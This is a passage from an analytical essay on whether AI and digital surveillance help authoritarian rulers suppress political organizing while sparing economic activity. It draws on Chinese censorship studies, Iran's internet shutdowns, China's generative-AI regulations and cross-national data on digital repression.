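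The episode shows that a government with extensive surveillance could not prevent a nationwide protest. It is weaker evidence about calibration, because the health codes were meant to enforce public health rules rather than find dissidents. Much of the anger was about the lockdowns, which people would have resented even if every code had been correct. In Henan, officials apparently picked out exactly the people they wanted to stop, so the problem wasn't a statistical error.

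Lockdowns hindered economic coordination on a huge scale, and the economic strain was one reason the government lifted them. Its technology did not spare it the choice between political control and economic growth. Yet the government stayed in power, and it could still pursue individual protesters after the crowds had gone home.

Regulation of algorithms also burdens business, though less visibly. Since March 2022, the Cyberspace Administration of China has required major platforms to file details of any recommendation system that could affect public opinion or mobilize people. Major updates can trigger a security review. Anastasopoulos and Lian read these filings as the record of a struggle over how much error the government will tolerate, though the rules cover commercial recommendation systems, not the software police use to find suspects. More important for the coordination-goods argument,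 a company that wants to improve its product may first have to satisfy officials whose main concern is politics.

### What a ruler loses without a free press

A free press helps opponents organize, but it also lets a ruler see what officials are doing. Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin modeled this tradeoff in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009). Their dictator wants officials to govern well but cannot observe them directly. Journalists expose the bad ones, which lets the dictator reward and punish officials according to their performance. A dictator with plenty of oil depends less on competent government, so he loses less by restricting the press. In data that follow countries over time, the economists found that the media were less free where oil wealth was greater, especially in nondemocratic countries.

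This agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's finding that oil and aid make it easier for a threatened ruler to cut freedoms. It also raises a problem for the 2005 definition. If a free press makes government more competent, closing it can slow growth even when every firm and researcher can still communicate freely. More precise censorship would not prevent this harm, because articles that expose a corrupt mayor often also bring the mayor's opponents together.

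Rulers also want to know how angry the public is. Henry Farrell explains in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) that some run opinion polls that only officials may read, or set up petition systems. In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari predicted that AI would do this far better, so that concentrating information, once a handicap for dictatorships, could become their "decisive advantage". Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace replied in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022 that AI would learn from the same distorted data that had always misled autocrats. Farrell admits that neither side had really tested its claim.

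The political scientist Eddie Yang tested one part of it, the authoritarian data problem, in his paper "The Digital Dictator's Dilemma". He began with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. According to Pluralistic's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships* (2023), the posts dated from the start of the pandemic, before platforms had to censor the subject, so Yang could treat them as what people say when they speak freely. He then used a Chinese company's censorship model to score how politically sensitive each post was. He also simulated users who kept quiet or disguised their views, to see how well a censorship AI performed when it learned from the posts that remained.

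The AI's accuracy fell as repression increased. It fell further in a simulated crisis, when people began to say what they really thought, in language that was rare in the AI's training data. Adding more censored posts made almost no difference. Adding posts by Chinese-language Twitter users improved accuracy considerably, but it remained well below that of a model trained on the uncensored posts. In the abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* reproduces, Yang notes the irony that "the existence of the free world can help boost AI's ability to censor". *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, a later version of the paper, reports the same pattern.

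The design has two weaknesses. People wrote more freely about the pandemic early on than they did later, but still with some fear, since police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang in January 2020 for warning colleagues about the virus. The test also measures accuracy against the judgments of a commercial model that was itself developed in a heavily censored country. It therefore cannot show how often the censors' software fails in practice, or whether it is good enough for the government's purposes, though it is good evidence that repression makes censorship AI worse.

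In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang argues that better algorithms, more computing power and more data will not solve the problem. His Twitter result suggests that a different kind of data can partly solve it. Relatedly, Yang and Roberts (2023) argue in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies are valuable to builders of repressive AI. Large language models are trained on text from around the world, so they may already have some of what Yang's censored models lacked. Law therefore advises Chinese dissidents on Western platforms to write plainly, so that they don't give the censors new examples of coded language. A crisis also produces new data, because people start to speak openly. The censors can then retrain their software, but it is unclear whether they can do so before the protests spread.

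Whether surveillance can replace a free press depends on what the ruler wants to know. *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, a framework for studying digital dictatorship, cites work by Seva Gunitsky on how social media give autocrats more accurate information about their populations. It also cites Xu Xu's finding that digital surveillance makes repression more targeted, so dictators spend less on buying people off. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* describes how the Chinese state keeps the internet useful as a source of information while making selected content slow or difficult to reach. Many users never notice this friction. But the paper also argues that censorship always has an economic cost because it makes information more expensive.

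AI seems better at profiling people than at judging what they write. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy: How Automated Censorship Works in China*, studied a commercial censorship system and found that its decisions differed notably from those of human censors and that its main strength was profiling users at scale. Police can use a profile to decide whom to question, but it is a poor substitute for a reporter who finds out why a clinic has no medicine. A ruler can use sensors and satellites to check some of what officials report, such as whether a road exists, but depends for much of the rest on the officials themselves, who have strong reasons to hide bad news.

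### From watching to enforcing

Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that however much autocrats can see, they still depend on people who may shirk, defect or disobey. A camera can identify a protester, but officers have to make the arrest. How much this matters depends on which coordination good the ruler is withholding. Software can delete a message without help from the police, but clearing a square of people who refuse to leave takes many officers, some of whom may have relatives in the crowd.

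Iran is the most extreme recent case. After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests began in 2022, the government installed AI street cameras to detect women who broke the dress code, which requires them to cover their hair and bodies. Many women kept defying it. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that in January 2026 millions of people across all 31 provinces joined the largest protests since 1979. The government put the uprising down with live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and Anastasopoulos and Lian write that more than 30,000 people may have died.

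The government still used open violence despite the cameras. But the cameras were meant to enforce a dress code, so their failure to stop an uprising is weak evidence about systems that police design for protests. Iran's enforcers also did not defect in large enough numbers to bring down the government. The use of foreign militias suggests that the government doubted its own forces, or at least wanted reinforcements, and it found people willing to shoot. Iran therefore supports Lian's claim that rulers still need enforcers, but it gives no reason to think that enforcers will usually refuse.

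Steven Feldstein, in *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, thinks that AI reduces this dependence. A ruler who relies on thousands of agents has to worry about each one's loyalty, and AI "helps solve principal-agent loyalty problems" because software does much of the watching. The fall in police hiring that Beraja and colleagues found in *AI-tocracy* fits this argument. If police can stop organizers early, they may also never have to face a crowd. But the ruler still needs technicians and a core of armed men, and the fewer there are, the more damage each can do by changing sides.

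Rory Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships* discusses a prediction by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that goes much further. Amodei argues that autocrats are limited today because they need people to carry out their orders, and that AI could remove this limit. Lian's objection would lose most of its force if machines could make arrests and break up crowds, though in Iran in 2026 people still did the killing. Margaret Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, tells Truex she expects AI to resemble social media, which sometimes helped protesters and sometimes governments, depending on who used it better.

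Feldstein doesn't think technology frees rulers from every constraint either. In *How Dictators’ Digital Dilemma Constrains Leaders’ Choices*, a book excerpt published by the Council on Foreign Relations, he writes that leaders who use digital repression must consider public backlash and damage to their reputations. More recently, in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, he and Shreya Joshi describe AI as a crucial tool of repression that also helps activists organize and expose corruption.

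### Threats from inside the regime

All of these arguments assume, as Bueno de Mesquita and Downs did, that rulers repress to stop opponents from organizing. In *The road to repression*, the political scientist José Kaire (2025) thinks they often do it to reassure their own side. He wanted to explain why many dictatorships became more repressive after they opened their economies, although economists such as Milton Friedman had expected the opposite.

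Kaire argues that party officials and military officers fear economic reform because it can enrich outsiders who may later force their way into power. If these insiders are strong enough to stage a coup, the ruler has to appease them, and one way is to crack down on the opposition. Mexican presidents, for example, compensated the party elite for accepting reforms by repressing an opposition they had long tolerated. If insiders are weak, a ruler can reform without this concession. In a 2026 interview, *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, Kaire says that about half of all autocracies became more repressive after liberalizing, and names Malaysia and Senegal as further examples.

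Defenders of the coordination account can reply that selectorate theory already includes these insiders as the winning coalition, and that a crackdown to protect their privileges could count as one of their rewards. The rise in repression that Kaire describes would also make sense if reform strengthened the opposition, as Bueno de Mesquita and Downs would expect. Comparing rulers with strong elites to those with weak ones helps separate the two explanations. If rulers with weak elites repress just as much after reform, the opposition is probably the reason, but if only rulers with strong elites do so, Kaire is probably right.

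Precision is less useful to a ruler of the kind Kaire describes. When a crackdown is meant to impress generals and party officials, they have to notice it, and the victims need not have been a threat to anyone. Feldstein writes that AI is particularly effective against challenges from outside the regime, which would make it less useful against a coup. A ruler can also use surveillance on insiders, but some of them are likely to be running the system.

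Kaire is interested in AI as a source of wealth. He points out that Xi Jinping has placed oversight of the industry close to his inner circle, promoted firms that share his priorities and disciplined more independent entrepreneurs. The promoted firms could produce a new elite that owes its success to Xi and gives him support outside the established elite. By Kaire's logic, Xi would then have less need to repress outsiders for the old elite's benefit, though Kaire says nobody yet knows how far the change will go.

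## Where the two sides disagree and what the evidence shows

The two sides disagree about whether AI lets rulers block political organizing without blocking business, and whether doing so keeps them in power longer. They also disagree about how much opponents gain from the same technology, and whether the strategy still works once a country is rich.

### Separating politics from business

Those who think AI helps autocrats expect it to make censorship precise enough to block messages that threaten the regime while letting harmless ones through. Their critics expect censors to keep blocking harmless messages, or to fall back on cruder methods when AI fails in a crisis.

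The best evidence that a government can filter this finely predates the AI tools now in use. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) collected posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before the censors could reach them, then checked repeatedly to see which posts had disappeared. They wanted to know whether the censors were removing criticism of the state or posts that might bring people together to act.

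They sorted the posts into 85 topics and found 87 sudden surges in discussion. They identified the event behind each surge and compared the share of posts that censors removed during the surge with the share removed at other times. When the event had the potential to start collective action, such as a protest or the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei, the share was on average 27 percentage points higher during the surge. For government policies it was 1 point lower, and for other news 4 points lower. Even scathing criticism of the country's leaders did not make a post more likely to be removed, though criticism of the censors did.

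This is close to what Bueno de Mesquita and Downs would predict. The least-censored surges included discussions of food and electricity prices and a solar company's earnings, information that businesses use. Censors did most of this work by hand, usually within a day. To suppress news of protests in the city of Zengcheng, for example, they would have had to distinguish posts about the protests from posts about the local lychee harvest.

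But the censors targeted both political and economic collective action. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a false rumor that iodized salt protected people from radiation set off panic buying in Zhejiang Province. The rumor had nothing to do with the state, yet censors removed a large share of the posts about it. They did the same to posts about children with lead poisoning from battery factories. A government that suppresses every kind of collective action also suppresses some warnings about products and hazards. King and colleagues did not measure that loss, and their method missed self-censorship and posts that software blocked before they appeared. Their main data also predate Xi Jinping's rise to power.

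Internet shutdowns are the clearest evidence on the other side, because they stop commerce along with protest. Iran's government cut off the internet during the mass protests of January 2026. Access was just beginning to return when the United States and Israel attacked on February 28, and the government imposed a second blackout that lasted 88 days. According to the Associated Press article *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026), Afshin Kolahi of Iran's Chamber of Commerce estimated the direct losses at $30–40 million a day and thought the indirect losses were probably twice that. At this rate, the direct losses from the second blackout would total $2.6–3.5 billion. Kolahi speaks for businesses, which have a reason to estimate high, but the communications minister put the losses for the core of the digital economy at $35 million a day. The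 authorities called the second blackout a military necessity, so only the January blackout is a straightforward case of a ruler withholding a coordination good.

Iran's government did try to protect business during the internet shutdown. RFE/RL's *Internet Shutdown Adds To The Costs Of War For Iranians* describes a "whitelist" of favored institutions, companies and individuals who kept their access, and a paid service called Internet Pro for business owners and academics. Mehdi Omidvar, a spokesman for Iran's Guilds Chamber, objected that a seller's connection is useless if the customers are offline. Many sellers were also too small for such a scheme. In DW's *Iran turns internet back on, but old restrictions remain* (2026), an Iranian digital rights researcher says that women in villages and small towns who sold dried fruit or handmade clothes online lost their income.

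Omidvar's objection would hold even without false positives. If the government had chosen exactly the right firms, those firms would still have needed to reach millions of ordinary people, who are also the people a ruler fears will protest. Satellite internet may force the state to take the still cruder step of cutting off electricity, one of the most important public goods for an economy. Digital Impact Lab's *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (2026) reports that a deputy communications minister said that month that the state would have to do this in a crisis, instead of cutting off the internet, if Starlink terminals spread widely.

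### China's rules for AI models

A chatbot that helps an engineer write code can also help an organizer write a leaflet, so AI models combine economic and strategic coordination in one product. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require companies offering these services to the public to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prevent output that incites subversion or separatism. Companies whose services have "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also carry out a security assessment and make the same algorithm filing as recommendation platforms.

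An earlier draft would have required this assessment of every public generative AI service, according to the Library of Congress (2023). The final rules also exempt companies and universities that develop or use AI without offering it to the public. Chinese regulators have therefore written into law something close to the distinction between strategic and economic coordination. But the narrower wording probably exempts few popular chatbots, since almost any of them could influence public opinion.

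A national standard in force since November 2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), explains how companies should test their models. Companies should keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, update it every week and test their models with at least 2,000 questions. At least 90 percent of sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks, which include discrimination and copyright infringement as well as subversion.

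Companies also need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and at least 500 that it should not refuse. The second set covers subjects such as China's political system, history and culture. It in effect tests for unnecessary refusals, so regulators evidently regard excessive censorship as a defect too. The Georgetown University center that translated the standard thinks it is unclear whether officials can enforce the stricter requirements while Chinese AI companies are competing so fiercely.

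The best-documented burden on developers is delay. Registration typically takes two to five months, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*, a long time in an industry where companies release new models several times a year. The delay has not stopped the market from growing. By the end of February 2026, companies had filed 796 generative AI services and registered another 481 applications or functions, according to Digital Policy Alert. Much less is known about how much companies spend on testing and compliance.

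Censorship also hurts users. Jennifer Pan, a Stanford political scientist who co-wrote the 2013 censorship study, told Truex that she once asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about visiting a section of the Great Wall. When Mao Zedong came up, the chatbot deleted the whole conversation, including the ticket prices and opening times. Pan said nobody knows how often politics disrupts ordinary tasks this way. One lost conversation is trivial, but companies are building many other products on the same models.

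### Does digital repression keep rulers in power?

If digital tools make it easier to withhold coordination goods, regimes that use them heavily should last longer and need less violence. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, tested both expectations with data from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), which asks experts to rate each country's politics. Their index combines six ratings. Four cover how much a government censors, monitors and shuts down social media, and how far it substitutes platforms it controls. The other two cover internet filtering and shutdowns. The sample covers dictatorships between 2001 and 2017, when 41 regimes collapsed.

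In an average year, a regime had a 3.7 percent chance of collapse. Regimes that scored one unit higher on the index, a little more than one standard deviation, had a yearly risk about 1.3 percentage points lower. Over ten years, that would reduce the chance of collapse from about 31 percent to about 22 percent. However, the result was not statistically significant under two other standard methods.

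Frantz and colleagues then found that when the same regime became more repressive online, its risk of collapse barely changed. This comparison is more relevant to a ruler deciding whether to buy new technology. The difference between regimes could mean that strong, well-organized governments both last longer and censor more. They write that "we cannot establish whether this is a causal relationship."

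The estimate is also much smaller than the 15 to 20 percent cut in yearly survival that the 2005 essay linked to a free press and civil liberties. A cut that size would lower a regime's chance of surviving the year from 96.3 percent to between 77 and 82 percent. The two figures measure different things, since a ruler can relax internet controls slightly without freeing the press. Still, a one-unit change on the index is large, and it is associated with a difference of only about one percentage point.

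The evidence on protest is stronger. When a regime's score rose by one unit, the chance of any protest in the following year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, from an average of 58 percent. This matters because protest has become a greater danger to dictators. Of the dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000, coups ended about a third and protests ended 16 percent. Between 2001 and 2017, the figures were about 9 percent for coups and 23 percent for protests. This shift is some reason to think Bueno de Mesquita and Downs were right to concentrate on opponents outside the regime, although the figures don't address why rulers repress, which is the subject of Kaire's argument about fearful elites.

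In years when regimes increased digital repression, torture and political killings also tended to increase. Frantz and colleagues conclude that dictators use digital tools to find the people they then attack. In Egypt, for instance, the government reportedly put spyware on dissidents' phones and arrested at least 33 opposition figures as a result. Frantz and colleagues also say that imprisonment increases, but their main measure covers only torture and killings.

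This result fits poorly with Lind's idea that surveillance lets a government rely on low-intensity repression, though an average across dictatorships may not describe China. It also concerns the internet more than AI. The data end in 2017, and the index gives a crude shutdown as much weight as sophisticated monitoring.

### Who gains more from AI?

Protest can become rarer without the regime becoming any safer, and a formal model by Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, helps explain why. In the model, a government decides how much effort to put into preventive repression, such as surveillance and censorship, which is meant to stop an opposition from forming. At the same time, an opposition group decides how much effort to put into organizing. The government falls only if it fails to prevent the opposition from organizing and the opposition then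 succeeds, so

chance of falling = (1 − S) × G

where S is the chance that preventive repression works and G is the chance that an opposition that does organize brings down the government.

In the model, new technology makes both repression and organizing easier. The government always represses more, partly because repression is easier and partly because it expects more trouble from the opposition. The opposition may organize more or less, because organizing is easier but also more likely to fail.

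Suppose technology raises S from 60 to 70 percent and G from 20 to 25 percent. The chance that the government falls drops from 8 to 7.5 percent. If G rises to 30 percent instead, the chance increases to 9 percent. In both cases fewer opposition movements get started, but those that do are more likely to bring down the government. Anyone who studied only the movements that got started would conclude that technology was helping the opposition.

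In Dragu and Lupu's model, even a technology that helps only the opposition increases preventive repression, because the government reacts to the greater threat. The government is still worse off and would rather block the technology. They suggest that WhatsApp might be an example. But their model leaves out economic growth. A real government that blocks a messaging app also takes it away from shopkeepers and their customers, which is the problem the 2005 essay addressed.

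In the model, more repression also always discourages the opposition, whereas Anastasopoulos and Lian think that false positives can create opponents. Pan and Margaret Roberts disagreed with parts of that argument when they spoke to Truex. Pan said Chinese officials willingly accept many false positives to avoid missing a real threat. She thinks the lockdowns caused a backlash in 2022 because they disrupted daily life for so much of the population, and that surveillance that harms only a small minority may never cause one. Roberts added that more accurate surveillance could reduce the backlash and so strengthen the system.

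Neither Pan nor Roberts expected AI to favor governments or citizens automatically. Roberts worried mainly about centralization. Social media spread information across millions of accounts, but people now get answers from a few AI models, and China can block ChatGPT and control the domestic alternatives. Pan pointed out that AI also produces far more material for a government to sort through, so surveillance may not become cheaper overall.

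Both also saw ways for citizens to benefit. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so skilled users can run a copy and remove some of the political restrictions. Roberts thought AI could do some of the work of the civil society groups that the Chinese government has largely crushed, such as searching thousands of official documents for evidence of corruption. A few people could then do what once took an organization, but they would still have to persuade others to act on what they found, which is the part of strategic coordination that governments most want to prevent.

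In a June 2026 assessment published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), Carrozza and colleagues distinguish between kinds of regime and consider the evidence mixed for established autocracies such as China. They cite the China Dissent Monitor, which has recorded a continuing rise in public dissent even as digital control has expanded. Many of these protests are about unpaid wages, demolished homes or seized land. The rise doesn't contradict Dragu and Lupu's prediction, which is about organized movements that threaten the government. A weaker economy could also explain the rise.

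Carrozza and colleagues think AI is more dangerous in countries that are becoming less democratic. China built its surveillance system over decades, on top of a large network of neighborhood committees and local police. A government without such a network can now buy much of the technology ready-made. Their view is plausible and fits Beraja and colleagues' finding that purchases of surveillance AI coincide with weakening institutions. But PRIO's own account of China describes how much the technology depends on people whom an importing country may not have. Pan also raised with Truex the risk that a supplier could cut off a government that relies on Chinese or American models.

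### The exception for rich countries

The 2005 finding on growth had an exception for the richest countries. One likely reason is that rich economies depend more on research and new ideas, which suffer when governments restrict information. Wright in effect expects AI to weaken this exception.

China is still much poorer than the richest countries, so it cannot settle the question yet. Frantz and colleagues' ranking of regimes by average digital repression, based on V-Dem data, offers a rough test. Of the top ten, only Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were rich, and both have oil income to offset economic losses from restricting freedoms. Singapore became rich without oil under a government that has used defamation suits to bankrupt its opponents, so a ruler can evidently withhold some political rights in a very rich economy. But Singapore was in the bottom third for digital repression.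 None of the top ten had become rich without oil, though there are too few rich autocracies to show that a country cannot do so while tightly controlling the internet.

AI research is one area where censorship may harm an advanced economy. China's Standardization Administration tells developers not to use any source of training data if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy." A source can be an entire website, so the rule would exclude a forum where 6 percent of the posts were illegal or "unhealthy," including all its discussions of physics or programming. Roberts also told Truex that DeepSeek had refused to answer some questions about Chinese legal documents and had given wrong answers to others.

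Yet Pan and Roberts both said that Chinese models perform very well at most tasks, and Roberts included science among them. The state also gives developers some help. The 2023 rules call for opening more public data for AI training, and Beraja and colleagues found that facial-recognition firms gain from police contracts. These benefits are easiest to see in products close to police work. Censorship probably does more harm in fields such as law, economics and public health, where researchers need accurate information about society. Nobody has measured the benefits and harms on a common scale, but the strength of Chinese AI is good evidence that censorship does not prevent advanced research in general.

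AI could also weaken the exception by changing which workers an economy needs. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that if AI does most of the valuable work, governments and companies will have less reason to invest in people. They compare this to the "resource curse", in which governments that rely on oil income neglect their citizens. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, income from AI would act like oil income if it didn't depend on citizens' work. A ruler who feared revolt could then cut freedoms and education without losing much revenue.

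If AI replaced the graduates whom China's economy now needs, universities would matter less to growth, and higher education would better fit the definition of a coordination good, which Bueno de Mesquita and Downs took it to be in 2005.

The best reply is that withholding education would also achieve less. If AI can do part of an organizer's work, as Roberts suggests, an opposition needs fewer graduates, so closing universities protects a ruler less. China already has tens of millions of graduates, and any who lost their jobs to AI would have the skills and a reason to organize. A ruler in that position would have more reason to control access to AI models than to universities.
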